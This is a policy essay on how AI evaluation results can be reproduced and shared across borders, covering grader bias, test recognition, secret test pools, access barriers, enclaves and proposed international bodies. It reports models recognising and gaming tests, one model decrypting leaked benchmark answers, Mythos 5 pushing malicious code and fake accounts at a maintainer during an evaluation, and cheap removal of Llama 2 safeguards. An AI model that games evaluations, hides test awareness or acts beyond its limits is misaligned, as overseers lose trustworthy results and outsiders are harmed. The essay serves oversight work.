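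Running more tasks with the same grader can make the estimated range for a result less reliable. In a simulation with one AI judge and one prompt, Messing found that a range meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000, because it had narrowed around a biased result.

Two tests can also produce the same total score but disagree on individual tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on the same 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds. E would be zero, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The model completed six of these with only the first scaffold and the other six with only the second. If some tasks involved fraud and others weapons, an authority would want to know which ones the model had completed. Laboratories that use the same tasks should therefore compare their results task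 by task.

Even perfect agreement does not make a result correct. For example, A and B might both use a toxic-language test that contains no coded slurs and get nearly the same result, even though the test misses much of the problem. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a stable answer and a correct one. The E score can help identify a careless laboratory, but not a mistake that both laboratories share.

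The model that people use may also behave differently from the one in the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's tests more realistic. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. The main cause seems to have been that the test environment differed from the real product, especially in how tools worked.

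OpenAI worked from its own product and its users' conversations, so an outside laboratory could easily make larger errors. It can still try the method with public collections of chats, which Williams and colleagues found gave weaker but useful forecasts.

### When the model recognises the test

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of conversations and asked which were tests. Given one test and one real conversation, the models could pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, and newer models from the same company did better than older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in this respect.

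A laboratory cannot rely on a model to mention when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, the newer model recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor. But it mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11%.

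It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In a quick experiment with one task, peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some hazards may look more like tests than others.

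Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models behave better in real use, but the experiment suggests a plausible explanation for the gap, that a model may misunderstand a test's purpose and try to satisfy the wrong one.

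The evidence means that two laboratories with similar, artificial-looking tests could agree closely and both be wrong about real use, though it does not justify adding a fixed number of points to every safety score. The laboratories could run part of the test on realistic tasks, and see whether the results change when they tell the model it is being tested. Developers should report such comparisons too. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that recognizing a test shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit records, but gave little indication of how the model would otherwise have behaved.

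When a model recognises a test, evaluators may need to draw a narrower conclusion from the result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit procedure that does this. For example, "the model is safe" could become "the model behaved safely in tests that it could identify". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who went further and declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

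### What a result must contain to be useful abroad

If laboratory A sends Germany only its 15% result, nobody there can calculate E or tell why B got 24%. A usable report would need at least the following.

| What to report | What laboratory A might write |
|---|---|
| The claim | How often this system completes harmful tasks in English; other products built on the model may differ |
| The exact system | Version 4.1, the company hosting it, the test dates, and whether safety filters were on |
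| The set-up | Full prompts, tools, scaffold version, temperature and computing budget |
| The counts | 30 successes in 200 tasks, with one attempt each and the outcome of every task |
| The grader | The AI judge and its instructions, and how many harmful answers it missed when humans checked a sample |
| The effort | Which prompts and settings the team tried, and why it rejected the others |
| The uncertainty | Plus or minus 5 points from the choice of tasks, and the results with two other graders |
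| Warning signs | Equipment faults, cheating, and any evidence that the model recognised the test |
| The expiry conditions | Which changes to the system would require a new test |

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers most of this. The outcome of each task deserves more emphasis than it usually gets, because a foreign laboratory can use it to recalculate the score, try a different limit, or look only at the harms its own law covers.

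### Publish the questions or keep them secret?

To repeat A's test exactly, B needs A's questions. If A publishes them, developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a later model may score well because its training data included the answers. The Network's guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private to limit this problem.

Encrypting a test's answers may not keep them from the model. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a web research test whose answers had leaked into papers and blog posts. In some cases the model also identified the test and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later found 11 more tasks that a group of agents had solved by unintended means, and reran those tasks with the leaks removed. The agents still solved eight, and their score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A leaked test of dangerous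 abilities could do more harm, because a model that recognised the questions might learn to refuse those and few others.

If test questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are fair, well translated or relevant. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a laboratory that sends the questions to a developer's own servers has shown them to the developer. The laboratory needs at least a promise that the developer will not keep the questions or train on them.

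A and B could avoid the worst problems of both approaches by building a shared pool of secret tasks and each drawing 200 at random. They could immediately publish the method, the grading rules, a few sample tasks and a digital fingerprint of the whole pool, so that others could later verify that nobody had altered it. They could publish all the tasks after retiring them. Until then, a laboratory outside the arrangement, such as one in Nairobi, would have to trust the tasks without seeing most of them, so A and B should let at least one outside laboratory inspect the pool before they use it.

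## What stops a foreign auditor from getting access?

Two laboratories can compare their results on a model only if both can test it. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations. It did not give the model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release.

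A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and adds that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration official explained the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models.

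The evidence that the US reversed its request is weaker. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had done so. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) states that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

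| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government bars all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the ban |
| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test; the UK institute tests OpenAI's Astra |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it |
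| 1 December | The UK institute publishes hacking tests of two Astra models |

The British tested Astra in the week of its release. The official had told Politico that US policy was to test every new frontier model first, so either the Americans had already finished testing Astra or they applied the policy unevenly. The institute's December paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer cannot arrange that, so OpenAI presumably cooperated. But the abstract doesn't say when the tests took place, so it is weak evidence that the institute again has access to models before release.

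### Should the home country test first?

OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical". A government that gets such a model early can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks, and each additional tester could leak secrets. These are good reasons for the US to want some priority, but weaker reasons for keeping an ally out. British testers can send requests to a model on the developer's computers without holding its weights, though they could still leak what they learn about attacking with it. The companies may be a bigger risk. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that the companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

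Waiting also means that British testers may find a flaw only after customers have the model. The US could get most of what it wants from a fixed head start of, say, two weeks, if the developer then also waits for the British results before release. Under an open-ended request, the developer may release the model as soon as the Americans are satisfied, without waiting for the British results.

### Access by invitation

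No American law gives a foreign institute the right to test a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, but the agreements were between the companies and the US government. The British arrangements are also voluntary.

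However, developers may not feel free to refuse an American request. In June, the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models for 18 days. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reports a White House official's reply that the administration does not approve companies' releases. After these events, a company might well treat a request about British testers as an order. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order, because it gives a court little legal basis to examine.

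The main American document on outside testing is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting with President Trump at the end of September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes broad requirements for third-party assessment and an independent board committee that reviews internal reports on the company's controls. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026) sees it as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

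Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It does not list access for foreign governments. A developer could presumably hire a British or German firm as its independent auditor, but a German authority could not require it to do so.

The EU is in a stronger position because the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market and fine a developer that refuses. If the US government told the Californian developer to withhold a model from the AI Office, the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments or stay out of Europe. Staying out could be attractive when the model is new and American customers are already waiting for it. The power to demand access therefore helps most once a product has European customers,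 and much less before release, when a test could do the most good.

### State secrets and export rules

A test of a private company's model can be a state secret, even though the model itself normally isn't. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to check whether Claude reveals sensitive nuclear information. To write a good test, the agency needs people who know which facts are dangerous, and the questions may reveal those facts. A foreign auditor without clearance may therefore learn that a model passed but not what it was tested on. Britain can partly get around this because a 1958 treaty lets it exchange nuclear secrets with the United States. Kenya has no such treaty, so its officials would have to accept the American result or ignore it.

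Export controls reach further, since they can apply to information that no government has classified. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. This is called a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at a screen may count if it reveals the technology. Suppose an American auditing firm sends a British employee to the developer's office to read training code. If the code is controlled for export to Britain, the developer needs a licence or an exemption before the employee can read it. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, which makes company lawyers cautious even where the rules probably allow access.

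Export controls matter more for deeper audits. A chatbot's ordinary answers are unlikely to reveal controlled technology, but its weights, source code and detailed training methods might. In January 2025 the US government announced controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, then said in May that it would withdraw them. An auditor planning a level 3 audit, which lasts several years, cannot assume that the rules will stay the same throughout.

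The June 2026 directive was much broader than the usual controls. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that it covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said that it could comply only by disabling both models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers. Jones attributes the directive to the Commerce Department's concern that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the directive after a national security review.

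A similar directive would also disrupt American auditors, because many of their researchers are foreign. It could stop an embedded assessment halfway through if the evaluators came from a British organisation such as Apollo Research. Governments could reduce this risk by giving named auditors from allied countries a standing exemption that covers specified tests and lasts for the whole audit. They would still have to decide which countries count as allies. An exemption for Britain would not help the applicant in Nairobi unless British testers shared their findings.

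### Trade secrets

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that shows its training methods to an auditor without a confidentiality agreement may lose the right to sue a rival that copies them. The agreement has to bind everyone who later sees the information, which is difficult when the auditor passes a report to a foreign authority. Freedom-of-information laws in that country may require the authority to release documents, and courts there may be slow to punish a leak.

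The AI Act lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. The American law that let the FDA share trade secrets with foreign medicine inspectors worked in much the same way. So a legal model exists, but each pair of governments has to negotiate its own arrangement, and regulators in small countries may wait a long time for one.

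Some trade agreements add another obstacle. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding source code as a condition of selling a product in its market. Negotiators wanted to prevent governments from forcing companies to hand over their technology. A regulator can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection, as long as it protects the code from disclosure. A Canadian authority could probably use this exception after an accident, but it would have a harder time defending a rule that every American developer must provide access to its code before selling anything in Canada.

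Developers can also exaggerate how much disclosure would help their competitors. A list of past safety failures, for example, may embarrass a company without helping its rivals. An auditor should be able to ask the company what a rival would gain from each item it wants to withhold.

### Other people's data

Auditors of the Munich hiring tool would want to see real applications, which are full of personal data. If the auditor is in California, EU law treats both sending the files there and letting the auditor view them remotely as a transfer. The transfer is simple if the European Commission has found that the auditor's country protects data adequately. For the United States, that finding covers only companies that have joined a particular scheme. Otherwise, the firm usually signs standard contractual clauses with the auditor and must consider whether laws in the auditor's country, such as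 those granting broad surveillance powers, would undermine them.

An audit for discrimination also needs the most sensitive data, because comparing how a tool treats ethnic groups requires knowing or estimating each person's ethnicity. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 let companies use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, including that no other party could access it. This condition protects applicants from careless handling of their data, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to discover that the tool treats them unfairly.

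Chatbot conversations pose the same problem on a larger scale. A developer's logs are among the best evidence of how people misuse a model, but they contain medical questions, business plans and other people's names. Removing names is often not enough, because the details of a story can identify the person who told it. Other governments have their own restrictions. China requires official approval before anyone gives data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement body, and the United States limits bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China and several other countries.

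The auditor can often avoid a data transfer by having the test run where the data is held. A German laboratory could run the American auditor's software on the applications and return only the totals. Even totals can identify people in small groups, so the laboratory would have to withhold a result based on, say, three applicants. The American auditor would also have to trust the laboratory to run the software properly.

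### Who pays when a test goes wrong?

Suppose an American auditor approves the Californian model, the Munich firm relies on the report, and rejected applicants later sue in Germany. The auditor may have capped its liability in a contract with the developer, but the applicants never signed that contract. Courts disagree about how far an auditor's responsibility extends, as they did over the PIP implants.

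Auditors in other fields limit their liability by stating that only named readers may rely on a report. An AI auditor could easily do the same, leaving a German authority able to read the report but not rely on it. The authority could pay to be a named reader. Legislators could also require auditors to carry insurance and cap their liability, except for gross negligence. A low cap would encourage more firms to do this work, but it would weaken one of the few pressures on them to be careful. Insurers also have very little experience of AI audits on which to base premiums.

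The test itself can also do harm. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an incident, identified in July 2026, in which models acted against real people who had no part in the British institute's hacking evaluations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. It has since improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

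If the code had spread, a victim could have blamed the institute for poor containment or Anthropic for a model that ignored its limits. A victim in a third country might have found it difficult to sue a British government body there. An access agreement should settle who compensates outsiders and who must warn them. A developer could reasonably refuse to switch off safeguards for a tester that cannot contain the model. This applies equally to American testers, since OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face the same summer.

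### Testing without permission

An auditor whom the developer has not invited can still open an ordinary account. The Kenyan laboratory, for example, could buy access to the Californian model and send it job applications in Swahili. But developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, as red-teamers do, and the company may close the account in the middle of a test. Some auditors cannot legitimately open an account at all, since some developers restrict where they offer their models. Anthropic, for example, does not offer its models in China.

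Computer-misuse laws make the risk worse, because they punish unauthorised access and often leave it unclear whether breaking a website's terms counts. Christian Sandvig, who helped start algorithm auditing, and other researchers challenged the American law in court because they wanted to create fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal court held that merely breaking the sites' terms this way would not be a crime under that law. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in another case the following year, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

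That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it does not fit AI well. A researcher who tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison has found a safety flaw, but perhaps not the kind of security flaw the policy covers. A foreign tester also has to satisfy at least two legal systems. The laboratory in Nairobi must obey Kenyan law as well as the law where the servers it attacks are located, which may be Oregon or Ireland. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 was written without a defence for research in the public interest.

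In 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI developers offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if they follow published rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, an independent body could review applications or handle appeals. Developers could do this now at little cost. To protect foreign auditors, the promise would need to cover testers in every country where the company sells its product, and prosecutors in those countries could still bring charges.

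### Countries with nobody to send

Legal permission is of little use to a country that has no auditors. The Network's members represent 35 countries, counting all 27 EU states through the EU's membership. Nearly 160 UN members are outside it. A few of these, including China and India, have set up their own AI safety bodies, but most have none.

Resources differ widely even among the members. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of the UK institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The institute has put its budget at about £66 million a year, while its American counterpart began in 2024 with about $10 million. Private evaluators of frontier models cluster in California and London, close to the developers and to the people they hope to hire. A government elsewhere that wants to commission an audit competes for these evaluators' time with developers that can offer them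 access to the next model.

Skilled staff can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. One full run of the Network's hacking exercise could use at most about 3 billion tokens per model, which would cost roughly $15,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. A Kenyan ministry could afford this, but it would find it harder to hire engineers who can spot errors in the test, such as a misnamed file, and harder still to keep them once a company in London offers several times the salary. Larger investigations, such as METR's into the Hugging Face break-in, cost far more.

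A country without an institute could require any company that sells AI to its public bodies to hand over existing audit reports, including the scope and the model version. It could also offer something that rich institutes lack, such as native speakers to grade answers, in return for the full results. Neighbours could share costs. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, all need tests in Swahili, and one good set of questions would serve all three.

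Regulators also have more bargaining power when they work together. A developer might leave the Kenyan market rather than open its records to a Kenyan regulator, but it would probably be less willing to leave the whole East African Community, which has more than 300 million people. Regulators there could start with hiring and lending tools, which they can largely audit without access to the model weights. Building a frontier laboratory in every capital would be a poor use of scarce experts.

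### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models remove most of these obstacles. The developer publishes the weights, so a laboratory in Nairobi can download them, study the model's internals and repeat a German test without asking anyone. American export rules generally do not cover published technology. The Network chose open models for its early exercises because of this open access, which also let CAISI examine DeepSeek's models without the company's permission. The laboratory still needs computers, and the largest models require expensive ones. The training data and the company's internal records usually stay private.

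Acting on an audit's results is much harder when the model is open. If auditors find a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the developer can repair it for everybody at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but cannot recall the old one from thousands of computers, and other people may already have altered it. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Even an accurate audit of the original would have been useless to anyone who encountered the altered copy.

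Responsibility then spreads over the original developer, whoever modified the model, the company that hosts it and the firm that built a product on it. Under an EU rule of thumb, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties for the modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. It is usually most practical for the German authority to enforce an audit result against the firm that sells the finished product in Germany. The Munich firm could record a digital fingerprint of the exact weights it uses and commission a new test when they change. These steps wouldn't affect a criminal who runs a private copy.

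### Rooms, enclaves and redactions

Companies that won't let secrets leave their premises can let auditors examine them on site. Britain tried this with the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, which in 2010 opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance could examine the source code of its network equipment. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by a British intelligence official supervised its work.

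The room helped inspectors find serious weaknesses in how Huawei wrote software. But for years they could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks, because they could not reliably rebuild the finished software from it. In 2018 the board concluded that it could give only limited assurance. AI auditors would face the same problem if they examined weights in a locked room while customers used a slightly different version. They would need proof from the developer's servers of which version was running. Export controls would also still apply, because a foreign auditor who reads controlled code in the room has received an export. The developer can also see who visits, how long they stay and often what they look for.

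A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides' secrets during a test. It is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The developer and the auditor first agree on the exact program that will run. The chip then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side checks the fingerprint before releasing the key to its own encrypted material, which is the weights for the developer and the questions for the auditor. The program runs the test inside the enclave and outputs the agreed result, perhaps a single score.

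OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, showed in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute that an evaluator could get a result without seeing the model and without the developer seeing the questions. The pilot used small systems, whereas a frontier model runs across many chips, and all the chips and the connections between them would need protection. Still, the method suits some of the hardest cases, such as tests that use secret questions about weapons or a shared pool of private tasks.

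Physical security is a weak point. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection of widely used enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The developer would normally own the server, and so would have that access. A neutral data centre with cameras and seals would help, but the developer would then have to worry about the data centre's staff.

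The auditor also cannot confirm from the enclave alone that the weights inside are the ones customers use. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights, but would also have to prove that its public service runs the same ones. Enclaves are poorly suited to exploratory work. A red-teamer reads an answer, gets an idea and tries something new, but each answer that leaves the enclave may reveal something about the model, and both sides must approve each new program. An enclave also does not let the auditor interview staff or read the company's internal emails.

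After the audit, the report also has to be shared across the border. The usual solution is to redact the sensitive parts, which lets the German authority read most of the report within days instead of waiting for a treaty. But the authority cannot tell whether a redaction hides instructions for an attack or an embarrassing failure. METR's statement about OpenAI's redactions helped because METR was the auditor and knew what had been removed. Auditors could go further and state the length of each redaction, the reason for it, who requested it, and whether the conclusion depends on the missing passage.

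For a high-stakes decision, the German authority might ask to send one official with suitable clearance to read the full report in California. The official could not take notes home, but could tell colleagues in Berlin whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. The colleagues would then be relying on a German who had read the report, which many authorities would find easier than trusting a foreign auditor or the developer. This would work only if the American government let the official in.

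## What international bodies are proposed, and could they work between rivals?

A German official who wants to read an American audit in full may need permission from the developer, the auditor and the US government. A Kenyan official would have to negotiate the same permissions separately. An international body could negotiate these permissions once for many countries. Two groups of political leaders called for steps toward such a body in the autumn of 2026, but neither the United States nor China signed either text.

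### What leaders signed in September and November

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the first text on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full wording and the official list of 22 names. The list has 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission, while *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counted von der Leyen among "22 leaders from 20 countries". More leaders may join.

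President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the second text on 9 November. The Élysée published the text in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the official list of signatories, with nine states and nine companies, appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and including the Japanese company Sakana AI.

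| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| States that signed both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | The same five |
| Other states | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
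| Main absentees | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | US, China, Germany, India, Google, Meta |

The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

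The Call uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but only governments can make testing compulsory by law, and the leaders did not promise to do so. The Call also sets no deadline or budget for the new institution. But Germany and Kenya have both signed it, so Kenya can at least remind Germany of its support for wider access to evaluation.

The Paris Declaration is more specific about sharing results. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include red-teaming methods, benchmarking tools and test results. A laboratory in Nairobi could use the repository even though Kenya did not sign. However, the declaration does not define "non-sensitive", and signatories could easily exclude findings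 on weapons or hacking, the findings that foreign authorities have most reason to want.

The promise on outside testing has even more exceptions. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already restricts its evaluators could argue that it is complying. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration does commit developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use, and it commits governments to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

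Another passage refers to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A Dutch authority could cite this wording to support accepting a British or Japanese standard, though it would still need the legal power to accept one.

Google and Meta are absent, but not everyone there opposes such measures. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request for government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The head of Anthropic and OpenAI's head of research also signed. The absence of the US and China is harder to remedy. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to broker a global agreement when the UK chairs the G20, which includes both countries and India.

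### What would a new institution vouch for?

Neither text describes how the institution would work. The four designs below would each require a German authority to trust something different.

| Design | What other countries would accept | What it would struggle with |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | That a country supervises its AI companies adequately | Regulators that look good only on paper |
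| An international inspectorate | That a company or state kept a particular commitment | Copied software and undeclared computers |
| A club of allied institutes | Test results from its members | Dangers from countries outside the club |
| An accreditor of private auditors | That an auditor is competent and independent | Developers and states that refuse to be audited |

### Certifying whole countries

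*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' systems for regulating AI, rather than individual companies or models. The proposal is modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee aviation and leaves them to check their own airlines. Certified countries could ban imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. The threat of losing trade would give governments a reason to join even if they cared little about safety.

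If the United States were certified, Germany could assume that American regulators supervise the Californian developer properly. If the United States later lost its certificate, Germany might have to ban the Munich hiring tool because it contains an American model. Few governments seem likely to carry out that threat against the country that supplies much of their AI.

Critics also worry that a global body would settle on weak common standards. A country might obtain a certificate by passing a law and opening an office, without hiring anyone who could test a model. Even an experienced regulator can fail, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Supporters can reply that a common minimum does not stop anyone from requiring more. The United States, for example, assesses for itself whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards before it allows airlines from those countries to expand their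 U.S. service.

The treatment of poorer countries is a more serious problem. Another model for Trager and colleagues is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. In February 2024 it put Kenya, which is not a member, on its list for increased monitoring. Kenya tightened its laws the following year, so such pressure can work, but Kenya had little say in the rules. An AI organisation could give poorer countries votes and help pay for their regulators before any trade ban begins. It could also require less of countries without frontier developers, which have much less to supervise.

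### Inspecting computers

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes another body, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The new agency would monitor whether countries enforced agreed safeguards on frontier AI, and would also promote research and share AI's benefits. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Manufacturers would give each chip an identity number, and inspectors would track the chips and check random samples.

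Chips are attractive to inspectors because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each item controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. A government would struggle to hide such a site from satellites, but it could still conceal what the computers were doing.

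But unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, and a thief could carry the copy away on a few storage drives. Inspectors who count chips would not find it. Belfield also accepts that the plan works only if progress continues to require enormous computing power. If better methods let a small data centre train a dangerous model, or let developers spread the training over many sites, inspectors would be watching the wrong places. The best defence of the plan is that the most capable models will probably appear first at the largest sites, so inspections could warn governments even if they cannot stop later copies.

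The nuclear record supports inspections but also shows that they can miss undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared sites. In response, governments agreed on broader inspection rights, which many countries later accepted. An AI inspectorate would need similar rights to visit undeclared sites.

Denying chips to countries could also deepen the inequality that the agency is meant to reduce. Kenya, for example, might lose access to advanced chips because it lacked a regulator for frontier developers, even though it has no such developers. Belfield would offset this by sharing research and access, but poorer countries would have good reason to ask for binding promises before accepting the restrictions.

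Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Governments have begun the first steps, which are to run frontier evaluations and develop the Network. They would then need to agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and try out data centre inspections.

### Starting with allies

A group of allied institutes could start sooner because its members already share methods and sometimes secrets. Germany might accept a British test of an AI model's hacking ability if both countries had agreed on the method, and British officials could show the sensitive parts to German officials. The Network could become such a group, but its members have not yet promised to accept each other's results.

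Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a related body for "technology stability" to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators through common recommendations and peer review, but has no legal power over them.

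A club that depends on American models also depends on American goodwill, which can disappear quickly, as the White House showed when it asked for models to be withheld from British testers. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that President Trump seemed to care only about beating China. The other members could still offer developers one recognised test in place of separate demands from Canada, Japan and Europe. Like regulators in East Africa, they would also have more bargaining power together.

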